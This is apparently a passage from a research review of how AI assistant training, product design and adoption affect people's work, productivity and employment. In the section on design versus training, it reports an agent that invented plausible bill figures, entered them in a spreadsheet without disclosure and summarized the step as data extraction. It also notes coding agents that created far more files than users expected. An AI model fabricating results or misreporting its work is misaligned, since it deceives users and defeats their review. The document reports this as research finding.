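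On a document-writing task, Wu and colleagues also trained a model with a reward made of the same three parts but applied only to the immediate reply. It did worse than the models whose reward covered later turns. Since the starting model and the parts of the reward were the same, this is fairly direct evidence that rating single replies makes an assistant less useful over a conversation.

The habit of asking questions carried over to a new kind of task, but the model was not very good at telling when it needed to ask. On a test with ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous ones and about 28 percent of the clear ones, compared with 16 percent and 10 percent for the original model.

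In one study, 201 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and participants spent 10.4 percent less time, or about three minutes of a half-hour session. One person complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything," while another liked that CollabLLM brought up things they had not thought of. Participants rated their own documents, so the study didn't measure whether other readers would have found them better.

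### From simulated users to real ones

The simulated user in CollabLLM is a language model told to play a person. Such users tend to be cooperative and to write clear, well-organized messages, whereas real users skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get annoyed.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulated user matters by training copies of one small assistant with different simulators and keeping everything else the same. Their setup resembles an assistance game. The simulated user has a goal that the assistant can't see, and two language models that know the goal score the conversation. One simulator was a language model playing a user. Another was further trained on what real people typed to OpenAI's chatbots.

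The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original in a study with 283 people and on WildBench, a benchmark of real requests where language models score the answers.

| Simulated user in training | Wins with real people | Wins on WildBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model playing a user | 51% | 55% |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 58% | 68% |

Training with the role-played user raised the assistant's training reward but made no detectable difference to people. Giving the role-player a personality trait, such as impatience, improved benchmark results but didn't close the gap, and neither did using a larger model to play the user.

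The assistant trained with the realistic user had its largest advantages in creative writing, role-playing and editing. In mathematics and coding, the two trained assistants did about equally well. In terms of the task model linking training objectives to jobs, this training seems to have changed the assistant's habits more than its abilities.

It isn't clear why CollabLLM, which also trained with role-played users, did better with real people. Its starting model was larger, its reward included engagement, and everyone in its study was writing a document. Any of these could explain the difference.

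Several projects from October 2026 try to make simulated users more useful. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains an agent with a learned simulator and turns the simulator's private thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies. The agent sees only the public conversation when it replies, as it would with a real user. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user also supplies the reward. Small assistants trained this way did better on WildBench than those whose reward came from a separate, larger judge, and the training took much less computing power. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) degrades the simulated user's messages before they reach the agent, to test whether practicing with a less informative user helps. It cites earlier work in which agents did worse with users who wandered off topic or lost patience, even though those users supplied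 every fact the agents needed.

The assistants in these experiments are far smaller than leading commercial models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that the startup Humans& planned to use reinforcement learning and build models that prompt workers for the information a task requires.

### Leaving the choices to the programmer

Questions also interrupt people. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant that doesn't ask any. It completes the predictable code and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make.

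The Empower method uses a language model to estimate how predictable each piece of a program is. Suppose a programmer has typed `for price in`, and the finished program continues as shown in the table. The probabilities are invented.

| Next piece | Probability | Probability of everything so far | Surprise in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `prices` | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| `:` | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
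| `if` | 0.35 | 0.31 | 1.71 |
| `price` | 0.80 | 0.24 | 2.03 |
| `>` | 0.40 | 0.10 | 3.35 |
| `limit` | 0.30 | 0.03 | 5.09 |

The last column is −log₂ of the column before it, and is a rough, single-sample estimate of entropy, or average unpredictability. Empower selects the longest continuation for which this estimate stays below a threshold, η. Setting η to 0.32 allows only text with a total probability above about 80 percent, so Empower selects `prices:` and stops before the body of the loop. Training then teaches the assistant to write exactly that much. The method doesn't need ratings, simulated users or knowledge of what the programmer is trying to build.

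The name comes from a measure called empowerment, which is the amount of influence someone's actions have on what happens later. Here, it is the information that the next piece of code carries about the rest of the program:

empowerment = H(next piece) − H(next piece, given the rest of the program) ≤ H(next piece)

H is entropy, and both terms are conditional on the code written so far. If the next piece is almost certain, H is close to zero, so writing it gives the programmer almost no influence and the assistant may as well do it. But high entropy doesn't guarantee much influence, since a variable's name can be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does. This justifies Empower's approach of completing predictable code, but the places where it stops won't always be important decisions.

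Ellis and colleagues compared Empower with the original Llama 3.1 8B, limited to 20-token suggestions. Eighteen people worked on a programming problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each assistant. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant came first.

| Measure | Empower | Original model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants who would prefer to use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
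| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion | 44 characters | 82 characters |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Empower made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and participants were 31 percent more likely to accept each one. But they accepted fewer in total, about 17 compared with 21, and Empower's suggestions were shorter. People seem to have liked an assistant that wrote less of their code. Eleven of 18 found its suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be chance.

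The study doesn't establish how much of this comes from stopping at the right places, since any assistant that made fewer and shorter suggestions might have been less annoying. In tests with a simulated programmer, Empower beat models with shorter limits and models trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. It also produced more correct programs than the alternatives, whether Google's Gemma 3 or Meta's Llama 3.3 simulated the programmer. However, both are language models, and the "human" code Empower learned from was Gemma 3's attempts at competition problems.

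The assistant in the human study also had a much looser threshold, η = 4, which allows continuations with a total probability as low as 1 in 16. In the example, it would write `prices: if price >`, which settles what to test and in which direction, and leave only the limit to the programmer. A tool-oriented design therefore depends on η as well as on the objective. Ellis and colleagues chose η = 4 because pilot participants tended to prefer it.

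### When people prefer help that harms them

The studies of CollabLLM, Empower and simulated users rely heavily on what people say they like. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort someone's beliefs, make value judgments for them or lead them to act against their own values. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of these effects got a thumbs-up more often than average.

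Claude sometimes wrote users' romantic messages for them, and the users apparently sent them unchanged. Some later regretted it. In a test with artificial prompts, an AI model trained to predict human preferences sometimes favored the riskier replies, so training on those preferences could encourage such replies.

These cases provide little evidence about ordinary office work. Severe risks appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations and were most common in areas such as relationships and health. The users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. But the result is a good reason to look for evidence besides user satisfaction before concluding that an assistant benefits people.

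Assistance games avoid part of this problem by scoring the actual goal, if someone can write it down, which is easy for a Minecraft house but hard for a blog post. CollabLLM's training on document writing measured success by how closely the text matched an existing article, so a person who changed their mind halfway and wrote something better would have scored badly.

### A better helper also saves labor

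In Minecraft, the simulated player working alone took 200 actions to complete 70.8 percent of a house, or 2.82 actions per percentage point. With AssistanceZero, it took 158 actions to complete 79.8 percent, or 1.98 per point, so human work per unit of output fell by 30 percent. With the more realistic player, it fell by 29 percent.

If a construction company got this result, it could build the same number of houses with 30 percent fewer hours. If it also cut its prices and the AI were free, total hours would fall 16 percent at a demand elasticity of 0.5 and rise 19 percent at 1.5, according to the formula from the consultancy example. An assistant that did the same amount of work without regard for the player's wishes would have the same effect on hours, as long as the houses were equally good.

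None of these projects sets out to preserve human work. Discounting rewards finishing sooner, and the Minecraft pair earns the same point whoever places the block. CollabLLM's reward goes down when the user has to read or write more. Ellis and colleagues judge coding assistants by a score that works the same way:

score = 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written) if the program works, otherwise 0

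A programmer who reads 500 suggested tokens and writes 200 scores 0.86 for a working program. If they write only 100, the score rises to 0.90. This is a sensible way to measure help, since most people would rather not type more than they have to. But an objective that is entirely about helping someone can still reduce the work an employer has to pay for.

The person remains necessary in an assistance game because they know the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues found that even the standard method could easily build a house when it had the blueprint. At work, the person who knows the goal is often a customer or a manager. An airline could train an assistant to work out what a mechanic is trying to do, which would leave the mechanic in charge of the repair. But it could also use the same mathematics to train an assistant to work out what the maintenance manager wants, and that assistant would replace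 the mechanic. Something similar happened on a small scale in the Minecraft study, where AssistanceZero helped the players but did the job of the human helper, and was already rated about three-quarters as highly.

Empower leaves design decisions to someone with expertise, at least when the threshold is strict, so based on Autor and Thompson's findings, it should tend to raise programmers' wages. An assistant that needs only a rough description of the goal would tend to lower them, because people who can't program could also use it. Users could give both excellent ratings despite their opposite effects on wages.

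Wages could not adjust in any of these studies. Wu and colleagues paid their participants $10 per conversation, so someone who finished 10.4 percent sooner earned about 12 percent more per hour. A company that pays a fixed price per blog post would probably lower that price once all its writers had the same assistant.

The sessions were also too short to show what happens to people's skills. Sharma and colleagues don't count losing a skill as disempowering if a person can still understand their situation and act on their values. Their example is sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. But a navigator who used to earn a living from that skill has still lost something. In the customer support study, researchers were able to look at how agents performed during outages of their AI tool. To find out whether CollabLLM or Empower makes people more capable, researchers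 would have to let people use it for months and then take it away.

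## How much does product design change what one model does to work?

A developer can change how an assistant works with people by changing its instructions or interface, without training it further. The same model can answer questions in a chat window, suggest the next line in a code editor, or process a company's invoices without supervision. If these choices determine whether people keep doing the work, the training objective has less effect on that outcome.

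### What Anthropic's usage labels count

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on what people use Anthropic's Claude models for. A Claude model reads a sample of conversations and assigns each to one of five types, which *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) groups under two labels.

| Type | What the user does | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive | Hands over a task with little back-and-forth | Automation |
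| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works through a task together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for comments on their own work | Augmentation |

The labels describe how a conversation went, not its effect on anyone's job. A tourist's request for Claude to translate a menu counts as automation, although no translator lost work. If a manager spends an hour revising a contract with Claude, that counts as augmentation, even if the company used to pay a lawyer to do it.

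*When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) sets a much stricter standard for augmentation. The gains must remain after subtracting the time people spend checking and repairing the AI's work, and people must still be able to overrule it. Junior workers must also keep getting the tasks that teach them judgment, which tend to be the routine, easily checked ones that companies hand to AI first. Conversation logs contain almost no evidence of whether these conditions are met.

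In the September 2025 edition, 77 percent of business use through the programming interface (API) was classified as automation, compared with about 50 percent of use in the chat product, Claude.ai. API requests come from a company's own software, which can submit 10,000 invoices without anyone discussing them with the model. People also use the two products for different work. Coding and office administration make up a larger share of API traffic, while education and writing make up a larger share of chats. The gap of about 27 points therefore reflects both the interface and differences in who uses each product and for what.

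The chat figures have gone up and down, as Anthropic (2026) reported in January:

| Month of the data | Automation | Augmentation | Directive conversations alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |

Some of the rise to August came from Appel and colleagues switching to a newer Claude model to label the conversations. When they labeled the August conversations with the previous model, automation's share was 45 percent instead of 49. The fall by November may reflect new product features, such as file creation and memory of past conversations, which Anthropic thinks could have encouraged people to stay involved. Models improved throughout the year, so capability alone can't explain why the share rose and then fell.

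Augmentation in chat edged up again in February 2026. In March, Anthropic reported that automation in the API data had "decreased sharply". A change in the traffic is a more likely cause than businesses giving work back to people. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had come to make up a large part of the API sample. It splits a job into many small requests, and the classifier labels each one as a separate task. A record from the middle of a job, full of error messages and corrections, may look like collaboration even if the programmer typed only one instruction.

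Suppose 77 of 100 API records count as automation, and Claude Code adds another 100, of which the classifier labels 40 as automation. The automation share drops to 58.5 percent even though people haven't taken back any work from AI. Anthropic describes coding as moving from chat to "more automated workflows" in the API, which fits a change in the mix of records better than a return to collaboration.

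In the March edition, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to revise work together with Claude, though Anthropic had guessed that they would hand over more. Their conversations also succeeded about 4 percentage points more often, by Claude's own assessment, than those of newer users with similar tasks, models and countries. Early adopters may simply be more skilled, and those who got poor results may have left.

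### The same model in two products

The most recent edition of Anthropic's index, from June 2026, comes closer to isolating the effect of the product because it compares conversations that led to the same kind of output. A classifier rated how much Claude decided on its own, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Anthropic reports that the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, compared with a single prompt for the median Claude Code session.

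Claude Code sessions also run more often on Opus, Anthropic's more capable class of model, which served 54 percent of them, compared with 10 percent of chat and Cowork conversations. But among sessions that used the mid-range Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points, or 70 percent of the original gap. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

That conclusion needs qualifying because people choose which product to use. Someone who wants a finished blog post can give the job to Claude Code, while someone who cares about every sentence can work through it in the chat window. Comparing sessions on the same model controls for differences between models, but not for differences in what people wanted.

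Users' intentions matter a good deal even within ordinary conversations. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 249,834 conversations and found that users led most collaborations and set their own level of control by how they prompted and followed up. Conversations about high-stakes work were nearly twice as long as those about throwaway tasks. To measure the effect of product design, researchers have to assign users to different versions.

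### A tutor and a plain chatbot

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a math topic, students practiced problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without any help. The classes differed only in what students could use during practice. Some had only their books and notes, while others also had either a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 or a tutor built on the same model. The researchers assigned whole classes to these conditions, and the school had filled the classes at random.

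The chatbot's instructions contained the problem and told the model to act as a tutor. The tutor's instructions also contained the correct solution, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and a rule to give hints without revealing the answer.

| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without help (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
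| Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. The tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent, and its effect on exam scores was indistinguishable from zero. Both used the same model, but a few paragraphs of instructions kept the tutor's students from learning less than their classmates. The tutor still didn't teach them more than a textbook did.

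The two versions differed in accuracy as well as in coaching. When the researchers asked the plain chatbot for the answer, as students most often did, it was right only 51 percent of the time. Bastani and colleagues think students did badly on the exam mainly because they had copied answers instead of working them out. They also tested whether the chatbot had taught students wrong methods, and found little sign that students did worse on exam questions whose practice versions it had often got wrong through faulty reasoning.

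This experiment is a short version of a test that the coding and writing assistants still lack, in which people use an AI for a while and then lose it. It also shows that people's own reports of what they have learned can be unreliable. Students with the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less, and students with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. In Anthropic's June survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 68 percent said they learn more with AI, and those who delegated most were as likely to say so as others. Anthropic acknowledges that such answers can't rule out a loss of skill.

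There is little evidence that a stronger model would have changed the result. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies, found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT, although GPT-4 is clearly better at reasoning than its predecessor. However, the pooled studies vary so much in other ways that a modest difference could easily go undetected.

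The tutor would be hard to copy in most workplaces, because teachers had written out the solution to every problem in advance. A company that already had the correct answers wouldn't need anyone to do the work. Students also couldn't easily get around the tutor, because a teacher and another staff member watched to make sure they opened no other websites.

### Ghostwriters, advisers and delegates

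In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan tested two designs on paid work. They asked experts and nonexperts to write advertisements, then ran the ads on social media and counted clicks. The language model did most of the writing in the ghostwriter design and commented on what the person had written in the sounding board design.

Nonexperts wrote better ads with the sounding board. The ghostwriter didn't significantly help them, and it made the experts' ads worse. The text of the ads suggests that people stayed too close to the model's draft, an effect known as anchoring.

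Under Anthropic's labels, the sounding board is augmentation and the ghostwriter is mostly automation, so the result seems to favor keeping people at work. But the sounding board also moved the nonexperts' ads closer in content to the experts' and narrowed the gap between the two groups. As with the customer support tool, that could make the best writers easier to replace, even though people still do all the writing with the sounding board.

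Keeping people involved doesn't always improve the result. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people took part in trading negotiations with help from an AI. Each person tried it as an adviser, as a coach, and as a delegate that negotiated for them. They liked the adviser best but earned the most when they had access to the delegate. The AI was equally capable in all three roles, and *Choose Your Agent* attributes the delegate's advantage to the absence of human intervention. People with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored its recommendations, partly out of concern for their relationship with the other traders.

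The two experiments are consistent if the best design depends on how much the person adds. An advertising expert knows things about customers that the model's draft leaves out, so a design that discourages the expert from writing wastes that knowledge. In a trading game with fixed payoffs, the person's changes mostly reduce earnings. An employer who looked only at earnings would pick the delegate, whatever the staff preferred. Some of those changes might be worthwhile in real life, where traders meet again and benefit from a reputation for fairness.

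### Code completion and coding agents

Software offers the most direct comparison between a tool that helps with the next step and one that does the whole job. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared how 20 students worked with GitHub Copilot, which suggested code and answered questions, and OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs programs by itself. The students had 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, and their tasks included fixing bugs in large existing projects. All used Copilot regularly but had never used a coding agent.

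| Measure | Copilot | OpenHands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks solved correctly | 25% | 60% |
| User's time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time, including the agent's own work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The agent halved the time programmers spent working on a task, but it did not finish the task any sooner. Programmers spent the other 15 minutes waiting, which one participant described as "just kind of sitting there". A programmer could use that time to start another task, or an employer could decide that it needs fewer programmers.

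The models were similar but not identical. OpenHands ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, while Copilot users could choose between that model and several others. The timings also rest on very few cases, since 25 percent of 20 people is five. Three of the four researchers worked at All Hands AI, which makes OpenHands.

Participants found the agent less tiring and felt able to do things they couldn't do before. But a majority said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, and many would not switch to the agent. Someone who doesn't understand the code can't easily correct it later, so people supervising an agent may gradually become less able to do so.

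Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, made a small design change when it made its agent the default way to use the product. Companies then merged 39 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), according to Schulz, writing on Cursor's own site about research by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago. LeadDev reports that the estimate compares 24 organizations that used the agent with 8 that did not, so a few unusual companies could have affected it a lot.

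Other evidence suggests that the gain depends on which tools people already had. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) followed open-source projects before and after their first contribution from a coding agent, and compared them with similar projects that had not adopted one. Where the agent was the first visible AI tool, commits (saved changes) rose by 36 percent and lines of code added by 77 percent. Where people already used an AI code editor, neither changed detectably. Code complexity rose in both groups, by 35 and 43 percent on a standard measure, which makes the code harder to follow and maintain. In the second group, complexity had begun to rise before projects adopted the agent, so the agent may not have caused all of the increase.

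*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, covers more than 100,000 developers and three generations of tools. MIT Sloan describes them as autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that complete an assigned task without oversight. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work without oversight brought it to 180 percent. Developers who already used the first kind of agent therefore made only 17 percent more commits when they added the second (2.8 / 2.4).

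The number of projects rose by only 50 percent, because people still had to do other parts of the job. The economists estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, even lower than in the hard-to-swap case in the example of software and analysts. Under that example's assumptions, doubling the software's effectiveness would more than double the output added by one more hour of human work. That benefits the people who do the remaining steps, for as long as AI can't do them. The three generations also use different models, so the study doesn't show how much of the increase came from the interface.

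### Freelancers who chose how to use AI

One widely quoted result seems to show that augmentation is the better of the two styles. In Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, AI sped people up by 24.3 percent when they used it for augmentation and slowed them down by 17.7 percent when they used it for automation. At those rates, a task that takes an hour unaided would take roughly 45 minutes with augmentation and 70 with automation.

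The researchers hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks such as analyzing attendance data or designing a logo, let them use any software, and recorded their screens. About a quarter of the freelancers used AI, and three quarters of those used it for particular steps, such as asking ChatGPT for design ideas. The augmentation group therefore had around nine people and the automation group around three.

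These few people also chose their own approach. Wang and colleagues note that those who handed over the whole task tended to know less about it, so they might have been slow without AI too. The extra time went into reviewing and debugging what the AI produced, which takes longer for someone who doesn't know what the result should look like. The numbers describe what happened to a dozen freelancers, and an employer can't use them to predict what would happen if it moved its staff from one style to the other.

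In the recordings, the steps taken by freelancers who used AI for augmentation matched those of unaided freelancers 77 percent of the time, not far below the 84 percent match among unaided freelancers. The match was only 40 percent for freelancers who used AI for automation, because they had stopped building things and started checking them.

Wang and colleagues also gave the tasks to AI agents working alone. The agents succeeded much less often than the freelancers but took 88 percent less time on tasks that both completed. Freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, and one of the agents cost $0.94. Given that difference, an employer might accept many failures if someone can spot them cheaply.

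### Where design runs up against training

Product design can clearly change which steps the worker does and which the model does. In the Turkish classrooms, it also changed whether students ended up with less skill. The training objective seems to matter most for what the model can do and for how it behaves when its instructions are vague or hard to enforce.

Bastani and colleagues gave the plain chatbot a vague instruction to act as a tutor, and students could still get answers by asking for them. GPT-4 had been trained on human preferences, which probably inclined it to give people what they ask for. A specific rule against revealing solutions worked much better than the general instruction to teach. But GPT-4 also got about half the answers wrong, which a rule couldn't fix, so teachers had to provide the solutions before it could give reliable hints.

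The CollabLLM experiments allow a rough comparison of prompting with training, since both versions began as the same small model. Telling the model to ask questions produced 27 percent of the improvement that training did on math problems and 46 percent on programming problems, so more than half of the gain depended on training. These figures come from simulated users and a model far weaker than today's. A model that follows instructions better might get a larger share of the improvement from a prompt.

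Coding agents, by contrast, tend to do too much. People who used OpenHands complained that it created far more files than they expected and didn't stop when it should have. One would expect this from a model rewarded for finishing tasks, though the study didn't test the cause. Product design can partly correct the tendency. The agent Manus checked with its users more often than the other agents that Wang and colleagues tried, including one that ran on models from the same family.

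Fabrication is harder to fix through design. One agent that couldn't read a set of scanned bills made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Wang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage this when it rewards a finished product without checking how the model got there. Showing the user a summary of each step wouldn't reliably expose the problem, because the summaries they generated often just repeated the original instruction. In this case, the summary described the agent as extracting data from receipts while it was inventing the entries, so a person reviewing it would have approved the work.

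In comparisons that hold the model fixed, the effect credited to the product also depends on how the model was trained. Claude Code can turn a single prompt into a finished article because Sonnet is reliable enough to work without correction. If uncorrected mistakes ruined most long jobs, users would soon go back to the chat window, and the same interface would lead to much less delegation.

Researchers could separate the effects of the training objective and product design by training one copy of a model to work alone and another to work with a partner, then giving people each copy both in a chat window and as an agent. None of the studies of people at work has done this, so nobody can yet quantify the objective's share of the effect.

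Employers can also redesign the jobs around the software. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said that Claude's most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces. An employer can do that without access to the model's training, and it can change a tutor's instructions in an afternoon. But it can just as easily delete the tutor's rule about giving hints if it starts to care more about immediate output than about what its staff learn.

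## What do employment data show?

Employers' decisions about AI should eventually show up in payroll records. The best-known payroll evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for US firms with more than 26 million workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They used GPT-4's ratings of how much a language model could speed up each occupation's tasks to rank the occupations and split them into five groups.

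Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 percent. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other groups. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employment in the whole sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

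The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations. Young workers already in those occupations did not leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate than before. Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs, though the records leave out bonuses and stock, which make up more of the pay in the most exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's labels for Claude conversations to compare occupations where people mostly hand tasks to Claude (automation) with those where they mostly work through tasks with it (augmentation). Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percent lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. Augmentation had no clear association with growth for that age group, but was associated with about 2 percent higher growth for workers in their forties.

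This is the study's most direct evidence that AI substitutes for workers in some jobs and complements them in others. But it is only weak evidence about training objectives, because all of these conversations were with Claude. Differences in training can't explain why the same family of models automates one occupation and augments another. Differences between tasks are a likelier explanation, since people tend to hand over work a model can finish and discuss the rest with it.

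### How solid is the gap?

Occupations more exposed to AI employ more college graduates, and controlling for education changes the results most. Young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference dropped to 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation. This adjustment wrongly removes part of AI's effect if generative AI is especially good at what colleges teach, but it is appropriate if the pandemic left new graduates less well prepared.

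Some of the decline also reverses an earlier boom. Relative to the least exposed fifth, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had returned it to its pre-pandemic level by the time ChatGPT came out, and the other 17 came later.

ADP's clients aren't typical of the economy either. Between 2022 and 2024, the employment gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revised study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) attribute the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised survey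 weights. They add that estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. Earlier versions of the study used such an estimate as the headline result.

Other US data are mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that new graduates from the majors most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among all recent graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change the result.

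Both findings can be true. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed, but doesn't count as a young worker in an exposed occupation and probably earns less. Stable pay within each occupation can therefore hide a loss for people who never enter it.

### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

Exposure ratings show which jobs AI could affect, but not which employers use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) investigated this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, using a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accounting, customer support and software development. They linked the survey answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

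By December 2024, the average effect on earnings and hours was about zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than 2 percent. This held even for people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations had also fallen in Denmark, but it had not fallen more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

Work did change in other ways. At workplaces with active AI initiatives, about 17 percent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. Chatbot users also switched occupations more often. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few switched to raise average earnings.

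About 40 percent of workers had used chatbots at work even where their employer did nothing to promote them, so the comparison between workplaces is mostly between more use and less, rather than between use and none. The Danish records also end before AI agents became common.

*Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) found a similar pattern in France. Firms cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI, but total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

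In the United States, firms that spend the most on AI have increased headcount faster than similar firms. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked the AI spending of 21,559 firms to employment histories from online professional profiles. They compared firms that had started paying for AI with similar firms that started later. Over the first two years, the top third by spending per employee grew headcount by 10.2 percent more than later adopters, and entry-level headcount by 12 percent more. The other firms that had started paying for AI showed no significant change. At the start, the heavy spenders averaged $33.67 per employee per month and the others $2.78, according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*.

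These findings don't establish that spending more on AI makes a firm hire more people. Adopters were already larger, more technical and growing faster, and the gains were concentrated in the information sector. The spending data include rented AI chips and payments for running models, so some heavy spenders may be startups that sell AI products and are hiring because they have just raised money from investors. Two of the researchers work for Ramp, the payments company that supplied the spending data, and the third works for Revelio Labs, which supplied the employment data.

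AI News (2026) describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which more than 90 percent of firms reported that AI had not changed their headcount over the previous three years.

The decline in jobs for young people appears when economists compare occupations, but mostly disappears when they compare firms. One explanation is that something other than AI has hurt young people in these occupations. Another is that AI also reduces hiring at firms that don't use it much, because they expect to need fewer people soon or lose business to competitors that do use it. Economists can't detect an effect by comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't use it much if it reaches both groups.

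### Job postings and freelance work

Job postings show which kinds of worker employers still want. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, used 34.8 million of them to study AI agents in particular:

1. They measured the weekly growth of agentic AI use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 models. They counted use as agentic if the model ended its response by calling a software tool, for example to run code.
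2. For each of 1,784 listed US companies, they estimated how strongly its stock price rose or fell with that growth, after allowing for the stock market as a whole. They treated this as the company's exposure to agents.
3. They compared postings by more and less exposed companies before and after September 29, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0.

Before the release, exposure made no detectable difference to postings. Over the following six months, a company one standard deviation more exposed had 4.7 percent lower growth in postings. The difference was 4.2 percent when the economists accounted for exposure to AI use in general, which had no clear effect by itself. For an average company, that is about 82 fewer postings out of 2,006. Advertised pay didn't fall.

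The difference depended on the kind of worker:

| Type of posting | Difference in growth over six months |
| --- | --- |
| Senior title | −0.4% |
| Other titles | −4.5% |
| Asks for six or more years of experience | +1.5% |
| Asks for up to five years | −4.9% |
| Expects the worker to use AI tools | −0.2% |
| Doesn't mention using AI tools | −5.2% |

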